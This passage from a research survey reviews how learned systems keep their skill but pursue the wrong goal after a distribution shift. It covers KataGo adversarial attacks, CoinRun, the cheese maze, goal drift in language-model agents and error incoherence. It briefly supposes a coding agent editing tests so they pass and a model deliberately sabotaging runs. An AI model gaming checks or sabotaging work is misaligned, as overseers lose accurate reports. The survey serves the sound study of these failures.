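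A later attack worked even when KataGo searched far more. It exploits the network's poor evaluation of whether large ring-shaped groups of stones are safe, and it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues examined three defences by training new attackers against each defended program. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first by adding positions from the attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional design.

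| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same, against a different attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
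| The same attacker, with more search for KataGo | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defended KataGo rarely lost to earlier attackers, as long as it searched at least a little. But new attackers kept finding variations, mostly on the same ring-shaped pattern. To human players, the variations differ only subtly and are all about equally easy to defend against.

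More search helps against some attacks. Eight times as many visits cut one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. Against others, even 65,536 visits are too few, although that is about a thousand times what KataGo needs for superhuman play. This is probably because search corrects a misjudgement only if it looks far enough ahead to reach a position that the network judges correctly, such as one where the stones are about to be captured. If the network makes the same mistake about every position on the way, most of the extra visits repeat it.

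KataGo chooses each move to win the game, but it loses to an opponent that an amateur could beat. It pursues its objective throughout, in that it chooses the plan it rates highest, but it fails badly at achieving that objective. These losses are therefore failures of capability robustness. The attackers were trained specifically to find such failures, so their win rates are weak evidence of how often KataGo would go wrong against an ordinary opponent with an unusual style.

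Interpretability work on chess has so far been narrower. Bush and colleagues cite 2024 evidence from Erik Jenner and colleagues that a chess-playing network looks ahead internally, but point out that this work didn't investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Evidence of look-ahead also doesn't show that it would persist in very unusual positions. A useful test would be to give the same network such positions both on its own and with a conventional search around it.

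### The same evaluator with and without search

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) ran such a test in classical planning, which covers problems with exact rules, such as stacking blocks or delivering goods. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, they trained a network to score actions by how many steps would remain to the goal. During training, these scores guided a search through practice problems, and the search results improved the scores. After training, the network can either take the action with the best score at each step, without looking ahead, or guide a search.

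The test problems were far bigger than the training ones. The largest block-stacking problem had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test, and the longest example solutions grew from 102 steps to 1,786. The network solved all 90 block-stacking tests without search, but 79% with it.

| Type of problem | Solved without search | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 100% | 79% |
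| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% |

Search lowered the success rate in eight of this benchmark's ten problem types and raised it in the other two, Sokoban and Floortile. One reason Aichmüller and colleagues give for the losses is the number of available actions. Each search could expand at most 10,000 of them, but one test problem offered more than 46 million at the first step.

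The other reason is that the network was better at ranking actions within one situation than at comparing actions across situations, and the cross-situation comparisons got worse faster on unfamiliar problems. Suppose that at a junction it estimates 90 remaining steps after the right action and 95 after the wrong one. Without search, it takes the right action and never goes back. But if it overestimates everything in the next situation by 20 steps, the best action there scores 109 instead of 89. A search that keeps earlier options open will then return to the wrong action, because 95 is lower than 109. Enough of these errors use up the search budget before the search reaches a solution. On the training problems, the estimates eventually became so accurate that the search hardly explored anything off its final route.

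The results changed when the problems were closer in size to the training ones and the search could expand up to 100,000 options. On new 10×10 Sokoban levels, the network solved 681 of 1,000 without search and all 1,000 with it. The network was also trained on computer-generated levels of PushWorld, another box-pushing puzzle, and tested on harder hand-designed levels with larger and more varied shapes. It solved 5 of the 63 usable levels without search and 48 with it. So search can solve many problems that a policy alone fails on after a shift, at least when it can explore enough alternatives.

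This evidence counts against a simple version of the comparison between systems that plan ahead and systems that don't. A policy that never looked beyond its next action coped with problems many times larger than any in its training, and using the same scores to plan ahead often made it worse. But the policy is more than a collection of memorised moves, because it learned from the results of many searches and describes a problem by the relations between its objects, which stay meaningful however many blocks there are.

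### What remains confounded

Several of these experiments vary the amount of search while keeping the trained network the same, so differences in training can't explain the results. They show that search helps if the evaluator is reasonably good and the search reaches far enough, but that otherwise it may not help or may do harm. However, KataGo and the planning network were both trained with search, so these comparisons don't show how a policy trained without it would generalise.

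In the Sokoban studies, the effects of planning are hard to separate from those of the network's architecture. The network applies the same weights to every square, so it can treat a seventh box just as it treats the first. This might explain much of its robustness to extra boxes, whether or not it plans. When Guez and colleagues replaced its grid-shaped memory with a flat one, the new network solved only 74% of ordinary levels. A simpler network with flat memory also gained nothing from extra thinking time. The smaller version of the original design does form plans, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, but they don't reach as far ahead. With seven boxes, it also lost over five times as much performance as the larger version, so forming plans isn't enough to make a network robust.

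The Go results suggest that the weakness doesn't come from the network's architecture. The vision transformer had the same weakness as the convolutional networks, and the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer without further training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training the programs against copies of themselves. Such opponents may never produce the positions that would reveal the mistake.

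Training methods can matter a great deal even when the architecture doesn't change. Aichmüller and colleagues used AlphaZero-style search to train a network with the same architecture as their own, then ran it without search. It solved 31% of the large block-stacking problems, while their own method solved 100%. They caution that more compute might have improved its result.

To test the 2019 argument, an experiment would have to take a searcher and a heuristic policy that perform equally well in training and compare them under the same shift. None of these experiments quite does this. The closest candidate for a heuristic Sokoban player was a conventional network without memory, which solved 96% of ordinary levels. But Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of that type, so it may not be a heuristic policy.

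All of these experiments also measure success by problems solved and games won, which is what training rewarded. They therefore test whether the planners remain skilled after a shift, but reveal little about which objective they pursue. In the Sokoban network's input, for instance, every target is a square of one particular colour. A network that aimed for squares of that colour, whatever their purpose, would have produced the same results on all of these levels as one that aimed for targets.

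## Experiments in which skill survives and the goal goes wrong

To find out which objective a system pursues, researchers need situations in which the candidate objectives favour different actions. Several teams have created such situations by keeping two things together throughout training, such as a coin and the end of a level, and separating them afterwards.

### The coin at the end of the level

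CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles to the right-hand end, but it generally went past the coin without collecting it.

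When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and varied the range of coin positions instead. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could reach coins anywhere.

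How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it seeks the coin. In a *CoinRun* replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because a character that keeps heading right often runs into the coin on the way.

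With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. More likely, the trained agent avoids the monsters and lava that stop the baseline, so it gets further and passes more coins. Its behaviour in individual levels supports this. In one, it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

A better baseline would be an equally skilled agent that ignores the coin. Shah and colleagues came close to this by making the coin invisible to their original agent, which then earned almost the same reward as before. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their own agent missed it less often, so it may still have been weakly attracted to the coin.

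### Surplus keys and a misleading partner

In CoinRun, "move right" and "get the coin" matched perfectly during training. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the match is only approximate. Matthew Barnett, who devised the lander with three rules, proposed a maze in which an agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. Langosco and colleagues built this environment with twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. They then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

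The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. The game displays collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those again, leaving a chest unopened. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may have been the easier goal to learn because it gives more frequent feedback than opening chests.

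Shah and colleagues found another case in an existing agent that had not been designed to fail. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner.

For the test, Shah and colleagues swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and did much worse than an agent acting at random. The agent could have noticed the problem, because its inputs included its past reward, and an agent trying to earn reward would have had good reason to leave the partner and explore. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The failure with the bad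 partner is of a kind that can do more harm, because the agent remained competent while pursuing the wrong goal.

### What these agents compute

These experiments show agents competently pursuing a wrong goal, but they don't show internal search. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers. Shah and colleagues use a definition that requires only that an agent's behaviour fits a goal, whether or not the agent represents that goal internally. A policy of fixed rules like the lander's could produce the same results. The experiments therefore confirm that behaviour can keep serving one objective while failing the training objective, but not that this happens for the reason given in 2019.

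Langosco and colleagues examined the CoinRun agent's critic. The agent's learning algorithm trains an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward and helps to improve the actor during training. The critic is the closest thing in this agent to an explicit evaluator. It predicted much higher reward at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its predictions.

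The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's ratings were highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on them would have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The actor may still contain its own evaluator, which this test could not reveal.

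A related maze experiment, in which a simulated mouse looks for cheese, provides more detailed evidence. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always within the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

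Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divide at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that predicted the network's choice from three distances was right 82.4% of the time. It used the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the distance along the maze's path from the fork to the cheese.

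Even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, the network was more likely to head for the cheese when it was closer to the fork in a straight line. These mazes have only one direct route between any two squares, so cheese behind a wall might be two squares away but thirty steps off. The network's behaviour is odd for a planner trying to reach the cheese quickly, which would go by the number of steps.

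The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each holding a 16×16 map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

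They could also redirect the network by hand. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network probably also track its location.

Further edits to the network's activity suggest that the mouse's attractions to the cheese and to the corner are partly separate. The researchers recorded how the activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this change made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They could strengthen the attraction to the corner but not weaken it. When they weakened the attraction to the cheese and strengthened the attraction to the corner at the same time, neither edit interfered with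 the other.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals". A single objective could combine these goals by giving the corner a fixed value and the cheese a value that rises as it appears closer. But that objective would summarise choices the researchers had already seen outside training, and a model based on the three distances still mispredicts more than one choice in six. Simpler objectives that explain the training behaviour do worse. "Reach the cheese" fails in 29% of the mazes with a fork, and "reach the corner" in at least 71%.

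The network is therefore a poor fit for the 2019 picture of a system that ranks all its plans by one internal objective. It does represent a target, which researchers can move while leaving its skill at navigating mazes largely intact. But a system can have such a target without searching, as a guided missile does. The study found where the network represents the cheese but not how the network finds its way there, so it doesn't show whether the network compares routes.

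### Why training leaves the goal open

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns on the lamp, and the training objective rewards only the light. A learned optimiser will press the button as often as it can, whether its internal objective is light or button presses. If somebody later cuts the wire, an optimiser with the button-press objective will keep pressing, while one with the light objective will look for another way to produce light.

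In the training data, the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, so a person who read the records could work out that the lamp is what matters. But training selects a system by its outputs, and both systems produce the same outputs. Training data can therefore contain information that identifies the right goal without that information affecting which goal the system learns.

Shah and colleagues studied agents in a small grid world, where an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. Collecting a shield earned no points. There were nearly always monsters about in the first 25 steps, so shields were worth collecting. An agent trained only on 25-step episodes then played for 200 steps. In the later stages the monsters were often all gone, but the agent kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on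 long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues add a counting argument. If many objectives fit the training data equally well and only one is right, they expect most learned optimisers that do well in training to be pseudo-aligned. But training doesn't necessarily select among these objectives at random, so their number alone doesn't determine how likely pseudo-alignment is. Langosco and colleagues expect the result to depend mostly on which goals a given network and learning algorithm favour.

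Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in what networks favour. They trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. Each agent then chose between two objects in 276 pairings, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. The researchers gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent would choose each object. An object that scores one point higher than another should be chosen 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairings correctly predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the rest.

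This much order is surprising, since nothing in training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. However, each preference is an average over 100 mazes, which would hide any effect of distance like the one Mini and colleagues found. Consistent choices also don't show that an agent computes scores.

Shape generally influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a single agent trained to reach a yellow line. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it isn't safe to assume that the same feature always has more influence. The order of training also matters, because agents often remained attracted to a feature from the first stage after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share that feature. Brown and Young could predict much of this from an agent's training history using a simple model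 with a few variables.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour alone can't reveal a goal, however much of it one sees. The paper is about inferring what humans want, but its basic argument applies to any agent, so watching the finished agent can't settle these questions.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent as a reward function $R$, which specifies its goal, and a *planner* $p$, which turns that goal into behaviour. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The CoinRun agent could have a reward for reaching the right-hand end and a planner that is good at getting there. It could have a reward for staying on the left and a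 planner that always chooses the worst available action. Or its reward could be zero everywhere, with a planner that simply runs right. All these descriptions give the same behaviour in every level, so testing the agent in more levels can't distinguish them.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but this doesn't help either. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. Then

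$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

so an agent that wants the opposite and plans perversely behaves in exactly the same way. A computer program that describes it needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the description with no goal at all is simpler still than the sensible one. (They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, so this part of the argument assumes a reasonable language.)

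If we already know how an agent behaves in every situation, the ambiguity does not affect our predictions, because all the descriptions imply the same behaviour. They imply different behaviour if the agent becomes better at planning. A competent agent that wants to go right would go right more efficiently, whereas a perverse agent that wants to stay on the left would turn round.

An observer can't choose between such descriptions from behaviour alone, and must also assume something about the planner or the goal. In a neural network, evidence from inside the network might support such an assumption. If researchers knew that a network searched for the plan with the highest predicted score and acted on it, they could rule out the perverse planner. The premise that a system searches therefore supports the prediction that it will stay competent, and also makes it more reasonable to infer its internal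 objective from its behaviour.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an agent's choices in new conditions can be unpredictable even to an observer who knows its goal and knows that it always chooses what its world model rates highest. They imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. It has correctly learned the effects of both treatments on its training patients, but then it meets patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level.

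Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree about everything the AI could have observed in training but disagree about the new patients. Working out the predicted rates of good outcomes from their equations gives:

| Patients and world model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
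| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment B, and one with the second model would give them treatment A. An observer who had watched either AI throughout training could not tell which model it had.

An agent's behaviour in training sometimes lets an observer rule out at least one decision it might make under a new condition, and Bellot and colleagues derive an exact test for when it does. This is more likely if the new condition was already common in training, or if the agent has learned the effects of its decisions in several environments. But if the agent knows only that something has changed and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training behaviour they have seen.

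These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is maximising. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that the agent may have internalised a goal that matches the training objective only in training. Bellot and colleagues consider this case briefly. In the medical example, an observer who knows the goal can be sure that the AI rates treatment B at most 40 percentage points below treatment A. If the AI pursues a proxy, and the observer knows only that at least 90% of good outcomes also count as good by the proxy, that limit rises to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to good outcomes, the limit is 100 points, the largest gap possible.

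### Training on situations that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which the right goal and the wrong one lead to different actions. In CoinRun, 2% of levels was enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share can also fail. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then scores, on average, at most 0.01 points below the optimum. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and a run that stops within 0.01 points of it may have learned that policy.

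Their alternative is to train the agent to minimise its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has high regret on the rare levels where the two goals call for different behaviour, so the adversary keeps presenting those levels until the agent improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels. This holds however rare the levels that distinguish the goals were in the original training data.

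They tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner; in another, it was usually on a dish; the third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training worked only when at least about 10% of levels separated the goals in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at even lower shares. The most advanced method worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

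That method used a separate program to calculate the best possible score for every level, and developers would rarely have such a program. Without one, the adversary has to estimate regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest score the agent had achieved on the level in place of the best possible score. If an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one, its estimated regret when it opens one again is 0, although its real regret is 2. The adversary then discards the level the agent most needs to practise. In keys and chests, the same method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

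Better regret estimates would help, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports one that improved the performance of every regret-based method tested. Even with perfect estimates, the adversary could use only levels that it can find or create. When no training level separated the goals, the method worked only if the adversary could edit levels into ones that did. The reward also has to be correct in these rare situations, which designers may not have thought about when they wrote it.

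If no reward is available in the new situations, another option is to ask people which goal they meant. Armstrong and colleagues tried this with a proprietary method. Their agent explored 50 of the new CoinRun levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, which amounted to "get the coin" and "go right". A person could then pick the right one after seeing one image for each. After some further training on the new levels, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. A version that received no human answer and pursued the average of both goals got it in 65.42%. The standard agent got it in 59.13%, but this comparison isn't quite fair because that agent had no practice on the new levels.

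Other researchers have tried to catch wrong goals by changing the agent's design. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which people can read. In a grid world where the goal was always in the same corner, people could see from the tree, before any test, that the agent had not learned to look for the goal itself. Readable trees are much harder to obtain for complicated tasks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives planning agents an estimator that can reject bad targets before the agents pursue them. The estimator is itself learned, so a shift could make it unreliable too.

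Varied training works best when designers know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay the same throughout training, and a system's goal could depend on any of them. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant. Its designers could have prevented this with a few training examples in which Alice preferred to stay at home, but before 2020 they would have had little reason to include them.

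## Whether language model agents hold to an objective in new situations

People now give long, unsupervised tasks to agents built on language models, and these agents constantly meet situations that their training didn't cover. We need to say which objective we mean before asking whether the agents keep pursuing it in those situations.

### Prompted goals, trained dispositions and internal objectives

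A *prompted goal* is an instruction in the text a model reads, such as "make all the tests in this program pass", and it can change from one run to the next. A *trained disposition* is a tendency a model shows across many prompts because of its training, such as keeping answers short or refusing certain requests. It may be no more than a heuristic. An internal objective in the 2019 sense is the criterion a model uses to rank the options it considers.

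Suppose a coding agent can't fix a program, so it edits the test until the test passes. Three explanations fit this behaviour. The agent may rank its options by whether the test will pass, as the prompt literally asked. It may rank them by what a grader would reward, and use the prompt only as a clue to that. Or it may not rank options at all, and training has left it with a habit of changing things until the error messages stop.

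Most of the evidence concerns prompted goals, and some of it also reveals dispositions. There is much less evidence about internal objectives. Language models often search by writing down several options and comparing them, but the reasons they write down may not determine their choice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore also uses probes to test whether an agent's internal activity contains information about the goal before and after it reasons. A probe can show that such information is present, but not that the agent uses it to choose. To show that a network playing Sokoban used its plan, researchers had to edit the plan and watch the network follow the new one. Finding an internal objective in a language model would require a similar intervention on whatever ranks its options.

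### Whether models use the abilities they have

An agent that misses its goal may lack the ability to reach it, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]},$$

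where $R$ is the score on a task. The three terms are the agent's actual score, the score of random choices, and the score the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. A weak agent that does its best scores 1, and so does a strong one.

One task is to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The agent can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10% of the block's height. The researchers first tested how well a model can measure by giving it a task that only involved measuring a block. They then simulated the towers that someone with the same measurement errors would build. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's towers 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

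Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in four such tasks. Most models scored below 1 in at least some of them, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that their shortfall may have been due to chance. Models usually fell short because they measured too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the heights for a further task than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although all the blocks were shorter than that.

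Measuring carried no penalty, so a system that chose every action for its effect on the tower would keep measuring as long as another reading might change its choice. These models stopped earlier, which counts against the idea that a prompted goal governs everything an agent does, even in a simple and familiar setting. The models could still have had an objective, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to finish quickly and keep their output short. A model whose objective included both a tall tower and a short transcript would still be pursuing that objective when it stopped early.

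The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, encouragement to "really go for it" raised performance, but not to the level the model's abilities allowed.

The method assumes that small tasks need less goal-directedness than large ones. It also assumes that a model understands how the steps fit together, because otherwise poor planning would look like lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's replies, so the results don't cover the models that search most. Today's agents are also far more capable than any of the eight models tested.

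*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* comes closer to testing a distributional shift. The agent it tested coped with changes to the environment that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The red object in the maze with the blue door is a cue of this kind.

### Drift during a long task

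An agent may start by following its goal and later stop pursuing it. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The prompt told the agent either to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profits. Different stocks suited each goal, so the researchers could tell from the agent's trades which goal it was pursuing.

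The main drift score compares each test run with a baseline run that has no distractions. If the agent spends 80% of its budget on stocks that fit its goal in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it follows its goal more closely in the test than in the baseline, the score is 0. Because negative differences count as 0, chance differences alone produce a little drift. If chance differences averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean score would still be 0.04, though this is too small to matter for the main results.

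In the first experiment, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no order to switch. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37, and agents told to maximise profits by 0.51 to 0.93. Adding an instruction to pursue the "one and only goal" and ignore the other almost eliminated the drift.

In the second, the prompt told the agent to maximise profits for a while as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch back to that goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even though some runs had more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) of profit-seeking before it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Agents generally drifted more through inaction, buying the right new stocks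 but failing to sell the old ones.

Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. They also kept the messages to the agent but replaced its past replies with random strings. The more random strings the agent had in its history, the more it drifted. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

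If an agent computes each trade from its goal, its past purchases matter only because they determine what it now owns, and having sought profits before gives it no reason to keep seeking them. The agents that drifted behaved more like the rats that kept pressing the lever after long training, except that all the agents' practice took place within one run and changed none of their parameters. The 2019 argument depends on the search using the same objective throughout. In these agents, the objective was a line of text at the top of a growing transcript, and everything below it could also influence their choices.

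The large drift away from profits is harder to interpret. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most, with scores above 0.9, while the weaker models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues had noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train into models. An agent that gives up profits because a client asks it to care about emissions has drifted from its prompted goal, but it may be consistently following a disposition it acquired in training. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models preferred low emissions or the messages favouring them were more persuasive.

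Arike and colleagues warn that their test is too easy for comparing later models and that real agents rarely face two such sharply opposed goals. A follow-up that builds on their code, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), concludes that pressure from the context can still undermine an agent's goal. One of the original experiments had already suggested this, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when continuing a transcript begun by GPT-4o mini, but never when continuing its own.

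### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If a model competently pursues the wrong objective, one would expect it to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how far this is true. They give a model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the answers are right on average but scattered.

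Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measure error as squared distance. Two models that each answer correctly 40% of the time can then have different incoherence:

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 40% |
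| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 60% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run.

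In all these tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are also harder, so the researchers compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer-than-median reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and Llama 3 models didn't follow it on the general knowledge questions.

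The less consistent errors in longer runs don't necessarily count against the expectation that more search means steadier pursuit of one objective, since a model may also write a lot because it has lost track of the task. When Hägele and colleagues instead raised the amount of reasoning that the models were allowed, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. This is a better test of the effect of extra search, because the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning, and it mildly supports the expectation. However, the effect was much smaller than the natural difference between long and short runs.

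Averaging several attempts also helped. It doesn't change bias but divides variance by the number of attempts, so averaging eight attempts by the second model in the table would cut its variance from 0.72 to 0.09 and its incoherence from 60% to 16%. Hägele and colleagues note that an agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks learned from examples to predict each step from the current position. When they ran by themselves for 2,048 steps, larger networks ended closer to the target, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably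 over many steps. They present this as an attempt to train a learned optimiser, but the networks only had to map positions to steps and didn't need to compare options. This makes them more like the missile with its steering formula than the maze planner. The experiment shows how small errors build up when a network follows a learned rule, but it is weaker evidence about systems that search.

A more general problem is that the measure counts rare failures as incoherent even when they are always the same. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in a share $w$ of runs and the correct answer in the rest. Its total error is $2w$ and its squared bias is $2w^2$, so its incoherence is $1 - w$. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in a hundred, in the same way each time, would therefore count as 99% incoherent. This can't explain the result of comparing long and short runs on the same question,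 where accuracy was similar, but it makes the measure a poor guide to rare and deliberate harm.

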